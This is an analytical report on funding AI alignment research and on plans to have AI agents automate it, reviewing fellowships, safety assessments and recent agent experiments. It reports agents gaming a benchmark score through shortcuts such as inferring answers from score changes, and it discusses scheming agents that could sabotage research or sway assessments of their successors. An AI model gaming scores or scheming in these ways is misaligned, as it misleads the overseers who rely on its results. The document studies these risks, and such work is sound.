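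Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, applicants were to hear a week later whether they had passed the first stage, and shortlisted applicants then wrote a full application. A week is enough to remove off-topic proposals, but the harder judgements had to come later.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced in February that the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of around £450,000 a project. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also offers grant holders computing power and an expert researcher to discuss their ideas with. Access to an expert is a sensible response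 to Wentworth's argument, since a complexity theorist who has never worked on alignment can find out early if they are solving the wrong problem.

The grants are too recent to judge by results. The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but by August the UK AI Security Institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It still expects to make other academic grants.

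Private funders are short of people to make these judgements. By one count, only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Staff at Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money, say they often don't pursue good ideas because nobody has time to think about them. Coefficient's technical safety team tripled through hiring in a year, though many of the recruits are fairly junior. New grantmakers let a funder consider more proposals, but they raise the quality of what it funds only if they are hard to fool.

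### Fellowships and the shortage of mentors

A research fellowship pays a newcomer for a few months, usually to work with an experienced mentor. The mentor could have done the work and can see where it goes wrong, so the funder doesn't have to judge every project, but does have to trust the mentor.

AI safety research fellowships have grown greatly. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish one that year, three or four times McAleese's figure for everyone doing technical safety work in September 2025. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an organisation, though less prestigious programmes probably have lower rates.

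If around 80% of the 2026 fellows stayed, most people in the field would soon have only a year or two of experience. Organisations don't have enough senior researchers to supervise them, and funders can pay for another thousand fellows much faster than they can produce a hundred good mentors. Hiring managers therefore look for the few candidates who can already work alone. AI systems have also begun to change the skills employers need, which seems to favour senior people further.

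Part of the shortage may be easier to fix than it sounds, because a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Some people who now hope to do research might achieve more by managing others. Programmes could also improve how they select people. Many fellowships leave places unfilled, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, so such selective programmes must be turning away many people who would have been good.

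Mentors also pass on their own view of the problem. A fellow learns to avoid the mistakes the mentor knows about, which is very useful for extending an existing line of work. If Soares is right that most of the field is missing the hard part, mentoring will produce many more people who miss it.

### Hiring famous mathematicians

Another recurring suggestion is to pay enormous salaries to proven geniuses instead of funding novices. The usual example is Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2006. Part of the appeal is that funders don't have to recognise talent themselves, because other mathematicians have already done so.

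Yudkowsky objected to this in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that these people had earned their reputations in fields where experts can soon tell whether a result is good, and that they may not do equally great work without that feedback. He didn't think anyone could pay them $5 million each and expect great alignment research. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were or be able to tell good work from bad, and neither would the funders, unless he evaluated it for them. He conceded that a very talented person who was young, interested and well read would have a better chance than a random person. He also had somewhat more hope for credibly promising to pay people large sums after they produced good work.

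Yudkowsky's alternative of rewarding good alignment work after it is done still needs a competent judge. Funders who can't tell good work from bad can't reward it afterwards either, and the only judge he offered was himself, though he lacks the stamina for the job. His objection is strongest against paying a genius to go away and solve alignment. It is much weaker against paying one to solve a problem that an alignment researcher has already turned into mathematics, such as ARC's aim of matching the accuracy of random sampling by analysing a network's structure. A mathematician could work on that problem with the same feedback as in any other branch of mathematics, and ARC would bear the risk that the theorem turns out not to matter.

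A few established academics have since moved into the field. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, spent two years at OpenAI from 2022. His best-known idea there was a watermark for AI-written text, which replaces the random part of a model's choice of words with a secret pattern that anyone holding the key can detect. The watermark is clever and useful, and it has a clear test of success, but it does little to align a superintelligence. This is roughly what Yudkowsky's argument would predict. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer from the University of Melbourne, had more effect on the direction of alignment research. He helped to start the programme in singular learning theory that Timaeus pursues, by spending years on a question he had chosen himself rather than by accepting a large offer.

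Two cases are limited evidence, and neither man received the kind of offer people have in mind for Tao. Making such an offer to a few willing mathematicians would cost little compared with the money now available. The funder would need to pair each of them with someone who knows how alignment methods fail, and such people are already scarce.

### Do alignment researchers add up?

Even a funder who could pick good researchers might not get an answer any sooner. Soares argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time, because each new person with a promising vision sets off in a new direction. In his view, Yudkowsky's work doesn't speed up Christiano's, and Wentworth's doesn't speed up either of theirs. Soares thought that assistants and a few like-minded colleagues could make one of these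 people perhaps twice as fast. He considered this normal and healthy for a young field, but it made him think that alignment needs many years however much anyone spends.

If a project's leader had to do half the work personally, one would expect unlimited help to speed the project up by a factor of two. For example, if the project would take the leader ten years alone, and others could take over five years' worth of the work, it would still take five years.

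One reply is that this describes early-stage theory, and that experiments are much easier to divide up. One person can train models with hidden goals while others build auditing tools, and the models and tools can then be tested together. Researchers can reuse each other's code and data without sharing a vision. Soares would probably answer that such work accumulates without addressing the hard part of the problem.

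Theorists do sometimes work together, as the UK institute's debate researchers and Timaeus did by merging in Resolution. If they speed up each other's work, that will be some evidence against Soares's view, though the merger is only a few months old.

Even if researchers don't speed each other up, adding more of them could help because each adds another chance of success. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% with ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 64% with fifty. These figures hold only if the attempts fail for different reasons. If every programme needs thirty years and the field has only five years, all fifty will fail. The funder also has to recognise the attempt that worked, and at the error rates in the first row of the table, eleven unsound proposals get through for every sound one.

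## The plan to have AI systems do alignment research

Spending more money doesn't quickly produce more experienced alignment researchers, but an AI company can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for. If those copies did good alignment research, the shortage of people would matter much less. But someone would still have to tell good research from bad, and there would be far more research to judge.

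### From a minimal viable product to an automated researcher

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed the plan in 2022. He called it a "minimal viable product", a software industry term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Because people may never solve the whole alignment problem themselves, he wanted to build an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to align more capable systems. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. Leike also found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, and wondered how good the best of a million ideas from a future model might be. The main danger he saw was that such a system might speed up AI progress in general even more.

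OpenAI adopted the plan a year later, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them. According to a footnote, a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

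The team never got close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, according to half a dozen unnamed sources in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*. One source said nobody had made clear whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The team, which had about 25 people at the end, did publish experiments on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, but the same source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to the reporter's questions. If the sources are right, the team's break-up in 2024 is very little evidence about whether the plan can work.

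OpenAI still has a version of this plan. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work on both AI capabilities and alignment under human supervision. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the company's coding agents write. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve their successors with little human help.

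Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could help to align themselves. By August, Anthropic was saying that automating alignment research was increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company thinks AI could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in some fields, including AI, as soon as early 2027. In October it retired the roadmap's main alignment goal, which concerned keeping its models in line with the document that describes how they should behave, and said it wanted more time to reflect on which alignment goals are most effective. If the company hands alignment research to AI systems within a year or two, it will need to know what to ask them for.

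### How one generation helps to check the next

The plan works in steps. Bowkis and colleagues describe a simplified version, in which a company builds a series of increasingly capable agents: Agent 0, Agent 1, Agent 2 and so on. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1 and to collect evidence about whether they have succeeded. From all this evidence, someone estimates

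P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

the probability that the new agent is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. It might be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. If it shows a low enough risk, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to produce the evidence about Agent N+2.

Even if people can't align a superintelligence directly, they might be able to use each AI system to help align a slightly better one. The plan depends on the first agent not scheming and on each risk assessment being calibrated, so that an estimated risk of 1% means a true risk of about 1%. Small risks also add up over many steps. If a company had a 1% chance of mistakenly deploying a scheming system at each of ten steps, it would have nearly a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of doing so at least once, and the scheming system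 would then help assess its own successor.

People would do less of the work as the agents improved. Eventually the agents might invent the measures of success and write the safety assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people.

Companies already base some important assessments on human judgement. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there. Most of its tests of this kind of ability had become too easy to be informative. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Judging whether a model is scheming is harder than judging what it can do, because a scheming model would try to influence the answer.

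The plan could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research. It could also fail because people and agents don't find a way to align the next system, but then the company would at least know that it had no solution. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with a third possibility, in which the agents are not scheming and the research looks convincing, but the assessment is still badly wrong.

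### Starting with the research people can check

Carlsmith gives the fullest case for trying the plan. He argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence without AI help, they could also build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would be one such AI, and a weaker one should be no harder to align. Delegating the research to such an AI would probably be faster than doing it unaided, and it might work even if people couldn't align a superintelligence on their own.

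The direct route already assumes that people can recognise a solution when another person finds it. But Carlsmith admits recognising one from an AI could be harder, because people judge research partly by who produced it. For example, a reader checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook can study the physics or look into the professors who wrote it, and most readers do some of both. A researcher usually has good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but may not have such evidence about an AI.

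People therefore need to be able to check as much of the research itself as possible. Carlsmith thinks scientists have a good record of judging experimental and formal work, although they still argue about which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. People have a much worse record with conceptual work, as long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics show.

Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people can evaluate it, not on how much thinking it took. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could check its mathematics and predictions, so Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research. When researchers first proposed training AI systems by debate, they had no good way to test the idea, so it was conceptual then. Now that models can hold a debate, researchers can test it with experiments.

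Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to help with the rest. Thousands of AI systems could test ways of helping people judge difficult arguments, such as breaking an argument into smaller parts. They could also study how models that work honestly on checkable tasks behave on other tasks, and look inside the networks for signs of dishonesty. Better methods might let people trust AI systems with conceptual work too.

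Nobody knows how far such methods will go. Carlsmith gives the example of a huge team of casual online workers evaluating new string theory research. Splitting the question into small pieces and letting the workers listen to AIs debate it would probably not be enough. He replies that the first goal is only research at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier to evaluate than the work of a superintelligence. That is fair, but it doesn't solve the other difficulty, which is that nobody knows the right answers in the most conceptual subjects. Researchers can test whether a method helps people judge physics problems with known answers, but they would then have to assume that it also helps with arguments about what a future AI might want.

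Even this first goal might need new concepts that nobody can test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it won't, and that much more experimental work of the current kind would be enough. But he accepts that somebody must still combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, and that this work is partly conceptual. So people can automate most of the research and still have to rely on weakly checked judgement when they decide whether to deploy the next system.

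The plan could also fail for practical reasons. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent research to train on and few experts to give feedback. A company has to put effort into making its agents good at alignment research, and then give them enough computing power and time. Carlsmith considers these problems extremely serious and says he has no fancy solution. The complaints from OpenAI's Superalignment team suggest that a company may not provide the resources even after an explicit public promise.

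### Would an AI repeat its teachers' mistakes?

A common objection, "garbage in, garbage out", is that people who don't know how to do alignment research will reward an AI for repeating their own bad ideas. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, attributes versions of this objection to Yudkowsky and Wentworth. The objection resembles the argument about ignorant clients, except that here the client also trains the expert.

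Clymer's answer is to reward good ways of reaching conclusions instead of the conclusions themselves. Trainers would give an agent a research question and score how it changes its mind in response to evidence and whether it notices the important uncertainties. To keep their own opinions out of the scores, they would choose questions they have no strong views on, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal.

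Developers could train several agents in slightly different ways and use them as a panel of advisers. When developers wanted to know whether to deploy a new model, the panel would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give a combined answer. Developers could test the training by leaving out all data from after 2020 and checking whether the agents predicted later events better than people can, or discovered things that researchers have found since.

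The proposal requires that the agents not be badly misaligned to begin with, and that they stay that way as they move from questions people can grade to questions they can't. If both conditions hold, Clymer says, developers are no worse off than if they had given the work to people, who also have biases and sometimes flatter their bosses. He doesn't claim the conditions will hold by default. An agent could pass all its training by learning to make its reasoning look reasonable to humans, and the difference would show only on the harder questions. He suggests that agents could watch each other for such changes and correct them, with people helping early on.

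In the comments, one critic said that Clymer had misunderstood the term AI "slop". According to the critic, people use it for work whose subtle faults make it hard to tell from good work, rather than for obviously bad work. The critic found that correcting a model's mathematics could take longer than doing it from scratch. Clymer replied that training would also teach the agents to look for subtle faults, insofar as people can identify them. This is a major limitation, since the worst faults are the ones people can't identify.

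The test on discoveries made after 2020 has a similar limit. It could show that an agent is a good researcher in fields where people now know the answer. In alignment, people can check whether an agent rediscovers a recent result but not whether the result will matter for a superintelligence. The critic also pointed out that an agent might behave differently once it noticed that it was doing original work that nobody could grade. Preventing this might mean withholding so much knowledge that the agent became useless for research.

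Another commenter distinguished between speeding up research and deferring to the AI. Agents that can do a week's machine learning work but have no interesting ideas of their own might speed up safety work by 5 to 10 times if they were cheap and fast enough, and people could still make the important judgements. To speed up a project fivefold, agents have to take over at least 80% of the work, even if they do their share instantly. The critic doubted that such agents could do that much of the necessary work.

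Clymer's panel would also need more trust than an agent that writes code for experiments. The agent can be useful even if a person has to check everything important, but the panel would give advice about deployment that nobody else could check. His argument gives a reason to think AI advice could be better than human advice, but it is less convincing as a way to tell when it is.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

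Bowkis and colleagues explain why deployment decisions are so difficult by dividing tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for a given experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. The boundary between the two is not sharp.

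Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people are very good at it, so they can train a model to do it. Training on human judgement becomes a problem when people make systematic errors. If reviewers tend to be too impressed by large experiments, for instance, training an agent on their approval will teach it to run large experiments whether or not they answer the question. Collecting more reviews won't help, because the new reviews will contain the same mistake.

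Some people hope that agents trained on many crisp tasks will become good at fuzzy ones too, and can point to how well models already write. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to judge, so people could train models on it directly. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence about how they will do on tasks where human approval is misleading.

One such task is deciding what an experiment on a stand-in, such as a deliberately misaligned model, shows about a superintelligence. Even a sound experiment may not apply to the system that researchers care about. The experiment's code and statistics are mostly crisp, but its relevance is a matter of judgement, and an agent could misjudge it without intending to deceive.

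Even work that looks crisp requires small judgements. An agent searching for bad behaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a scenario, interpret what happens and decide how to report it. Each choice affects what people conclude from the results. Choosing which lines of research to fund is another fuzzy task, and it matters because the assessment can include only the evidence that somebody decided to collect.

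The problem grows when agents also choose the measures. In the experiments on weak supervisors, researchers measured success by how much of the performance gap between the weak and strong models they closed. People invented that measure and can argue about its faults. If an agent invents the next one and thousands of other agents try to improve their scores on it, a single hidden fault will affect all their results.

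### Ten tests with one flaw

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Even if every paper reports its own results correctly and states its uncertainty accurately, the overall assessment can be far too confident if the papers could all be misleading for the same reason.

Suppose developers run ten tests on a dangerous system, and each has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If there is also a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss, the chance rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 5%, which is more than 8,000 times higher.

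| Number of tests | Chance that all miss, if independent | With a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |
| 20 | less than one in a billion | 5.0% |

After the first few tests, running more of the same kind achieves almost nothing. Developers would do better to look for the flaw these tests share, or to add a test that doesn't have it.

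The effect on the safety assessment is just as large. Suppose developers think, before testing, that there is a 20% chance the system is dangerous, and suppose the tests never raise a false alarm. If all ten tests find nothing, someone who treats them as independent puts the remaining risk at about 1.5 in a million, while someone who allows for the shared flaw puts it at about 1 in 80. Both estimates are based on the same results, and those results don't show which estimate is right.

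The 5% is invented. In a real assessment, somebody would have to estimate it, which is another fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Without the reader knowing it, all ten might assume that a model's behaviour comes from a character it learned from human writing. If that is the wrong way to understand the new agent, all ten could be wrong for the same reason.

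Such links are fairly easy to notice when papers share data or methods, but a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are related. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records whether the first lands heads, whether the second lands heads, and whether the two match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but you can work out the third from any two. A reviewer who compared papers only in pairs could miss a pattern like this.

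The links can also change when an agent gains a new ability. Many papers might reasonably assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. Once an agent learns to do that, all those papers become unreliable at once. A company could avoid some of this complexity by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses them, the company has to trust the agent's choice.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

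Human research contains errors of all these kinds too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in AI research may be harder to find. The first, which they call optimisation pressure, is that training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 90, and training removes exactly those 90. The research is now much better, but another review would miss all ten remaining mistakes. Choosing the best of Leike's million ideas could have a similar effect, because the idea that most impresses a reviewer may be the one with the best-hidden fault.

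AI systems also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name. A reviewer could easily fix this, but may not think to look for it. The model might also recognize a test by its writing style, since models can sometimes identify a text's author from small clues. A human reviewer probably wouldn't check for that.

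The third reason is that AI researchers may be less independent of one another than human ones. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so a thousand copies may all make the same mistake. Clymer's panel has this weakness if its members differ only slightly in their training. The fourth reason is that agents could produce so many papers that reviewers would have to hurry. A larger body of evidence could also contain more hidden connections.

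Finally, the solution for aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all. The agents might use concepts that have no human equivalent, or rely on patterns learned from more data than any person could read. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time might then be unable to find a mistake.

These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they matter together. Bowkis and colleagues support them partly with errors that current models make, such as convincing but false proofs and exaggerated claims about unfinished work. They acknowledge that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at the moment, but predict that this will change as agents take on work that is harder to check. That prediction is partly conceptual and concerns systems nobody has built, so anyone who distrusts long arguments about future AI has reason to be somewhat cautious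 about this one too.

### Is human research any better?

Human researchers also share assumptions. A generation of physicists believed in the aether, and alignment researchers often learn the subject from the same few mentors. Human researchers also want reviewers' approval, although their careers don't select for this as thoroughly as millions of rounds of training could. If human research is the standard, AI research can be worth using even if it contains hidden errors.

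Research done by AI systems is in some ways easier to check than research done by people. A company can record everything an agent does, run the same study again with different instructions, or have models from several developers do it separately. Human scientists rarely repeat each other's work so thoroughly, because it is expensive and does little for their careers. These checks would reveal carelessness and some kinds of bias, but not an assumption the models share because they all learned it from the same human writing.

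The case for delegating alignment research to AI also depends on how much time people have. If superintelligence is several decades away, companies can let people do the research slowly and use AI only where they can check it. If it is a few years away and nobody slows down, people working without AI may finish only a small part of the necessary research. Carlsmith's case for delegating research to AI is strongest in this second situation. He thinks it would be unwise to count on the problem being easy, on a long global pause, or on copying human brains into computers to get more researchers.

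Bowkis and colleagues don't say that companies should refuse the help either. Their argument matters much more for some tasks than for others. An undetected error in one idea for an experiment wastes some time, but an undetected error in a safety assessment could persuade a company to deploy a system that it would otherwise have kept switched off. OpenAI's 2023 standard of convincing the machine learning and safety community would not protect against this, because the danger is that the flawed evidence is convincing. It therefore makes sense to give agents much of the experimental work well before giving them the final judgement, provided that people don't base their decisions on the amount of evidence alone.

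### Is capabilities research easier to automate?

The plan also depends on which kind of research AI systems speed up most. If they help much more with making AI powerful than with making it safe, each new generation of AI will arrive before anyone is ready for it. Leike had a similar worry early on about speeding up AI progress in general.

There is a good argument that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because its feedback is fast and safe. Benchmark scores quickly show whether a change worked, sales eventually show whether customers find the model useful, and a failed attempt wastes only time and money. Researchers trying to align a superintelligence have none of these advantages.

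Carlsmith thinks the difference is real but smaller than this suggests. Capabilities researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Agents already cheat on coding tasks central to that work. A company that asked an AI for a plan to build more powerful systems might get back its own mistaken theory, more persuasively worded. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, and the solutions should help alignment research too. Alignment researchers can also use scores for part of their work, for example to measure how often a model lies or flatters the user.

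Those commercial reasons are weakest where alignment research most needs help. A company can make a lot of money from an agent that does reliable biology or programming, and biologists can check its work with experiments. The company has less to gain from an agent good at judging whether ten reassuring papers share a false assumption. Solutions from other sciences might also come too late if companies automate AI research first. So the claim is probably true of the most important alignment work and less clearly true of ordinary experiments, though nobody has shown how large the gap is.

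If capabilities pull ahead, Carlsmith thinks companies will have to hold them back while alignment research catches up, and he considers this important even if automating that research goes well. OpenAI likewise says it can't assume alignment will keep pace, and it will slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. But slowing down one model doesn't automatically free resources for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time. In the reinforcement learning work it analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, and increased use on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

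## What AI systems have achieved as alignment researchers

So far, AI agents have done well at alignment tasks where a computer can score each attempt, and badly at research questions where a person has to judge the result. Nearly all the evidence dates from 2026, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which hopes to automate alignment research. Some headline figures compare dissimilar things.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

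In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that resembles supervising a superintelligence. A small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, labels the training data, often wrongly, and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters, learns from those labels. The small model stands in for human supervisors and the larger one for the superintelligence.

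The aim is for the student to end up better than its teacher. This is possible because the larger model already has abilities from its earlier training, and even unreliable labels can bring them out. To measure success, researchers compare the student with its teacher, and also with a copy of the student that learned from correct labels:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak model) / (strong ceiling − weak model).

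Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chatbot answers 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% after training on correct labels. If the student reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25, of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score at choosing between chat answers was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 an hour. In the example above, a score of 0.97 would mean that the student was right 79.4% of the time. *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*, a French news article from Clubic, therefore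 wrongly reports the result as a 97% success rate.

Each agent could run its own experiments and send predictions to a server for scoring as often as it liked. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. The researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data, and let it decide everything else. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps also hurt performance, because it kept the agents from trying a small experiment before committing to an idea. Asking Claude for a long list of specific ideas in advance hurt too, since many that sounded principled didn't work.

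Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful approaches to fail. In one method, which scored 0.75, an agent looked at how the larger model internally grouped the training examples, then kept the half whose labels fitted those groups best. The researchers found this idea rather alien but could still follow it. They spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them, though this may not hold for people who could not have done the research themselves.

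The comparison with people favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people also tuned only existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Because the agents could submit unlimited predictions, they could keep whatever happened to score well. Wen and colleagues admit that their test data therefore worked more like practice data.

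### Do the methods work elsewhere?

A better test is whether the methods work on data the agents hadn't used. The researchers applied two of them to judging whether answers to maths problems and computer programs were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the larger model's guesses before training, which are much poorer for code.

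The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. According to the technical report, this method had scored 0.78 on the chat task and was not the one that scored 0.97. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production, and Anthropic's summary also describes the tested method as the most effective one. Neither account gives a result at that scale for the method that scored 0.97.

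Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly. The method corrects the teacher's mistakes using a model's own preferences between two answers, and they measured those preferences only in the simplest way. They may be right, but the only attempt on a large model failed, so there is little reason yet to think the agents found a general way for weak supervisors to train strong models.

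Anthropic chose this problem partly because a general solution could help with fuzzy tasks. People could act as the weak teacher, say by judging which research projects are worthwhile, and a model trained on their judgements might become better at this than they are. But the formula requires a student trained on correct labels. Nobody has those labels for fuzzy tasks, so nobody could measure how well the method had worked there.

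### Gaming the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others repeated the training with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best, or worked out some of the correct answers from small changes in their scores. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

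The researchers had worked hard to prevent this. For the coding task, they had mixed programs written by several models so that an agent couldn't exploit any one model's style. The agents still worked out which programs came from the same model, and which of those groups tended to be correct. None of the researchers had predicted any of the tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, such as ten across hundreds of hours.

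Testing on somewhat different problems, the usual way to expose a shortcut, didn't reliably work either. Some of the tricks for maths and code also worked on the harder problems the researchers had set aside, because the same patterns occurred there. People recognised the tricks by reading what the agents had done, and a client who looked only at the score might have accepted some of them as solutions.

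### Ten known failures

Other experiments gave agents problems closer to the everyday work of a safety team. The first was a modest one in March, shortly before the weak-to-strong study. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs a particular fault in a model. The agent starts with one example of bad behaviour, guesses what triggers it, and writes many similar prompts along with harmless versions. It then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the mix of examples each time. On a public test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one model's failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, with little change in its general abilities. A second model lost other abilities so easily that the agent devoted 85% of the training to preserving them, and the model became only slightly less sycophantic.

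A3 follows a fairly fixed procedure. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents much more freedom. They chose ten well-known ways that models misbehave, and a small open model to repair for each. Four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel and repeated this cycle:

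1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, which it can't change after seeing the result.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code and blocks any method that uses test data or copies a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scores the model on three to five public benchmarks and posts the result for all the agents to see.

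This continued until scores stopped improving, for at most 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the percentage of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets 0, rather than the 60% an ordinary average would give. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, school maths or following instructions.

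| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States something it knows is false when pressured | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect its answer | 60% | 2× |
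| Privacy violation | Misuses personal information | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The last column covers a further test, in which the researchers applied the agents' method to a larger model. Anthropic's pages list that model as 4.5 times the size of the original in some places and 4.7 times in others, and both are right. For deception, the researchers went from 2 billion parameters to 9 billion (4.5 times), and for power seeking they went from 3 billion to 14 billion (4.7 times), the largest jump in the study.

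Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method beat the original model on this benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The repaired models also did better in nearly all tests with Petri, an automated auditing tool, which used conversations of up to five turns. These results are better evidence than the 0.97 from April, because the agents couldn't keep submitting until they did well on the hidden tests. The result didn't generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, so having several sources of feedback mattered.

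### Twenty-eight researchers with eight hours each

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people on seven of the ten failures. Each person had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas in total, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

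Anthropic illustrates this with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to outperform the people.

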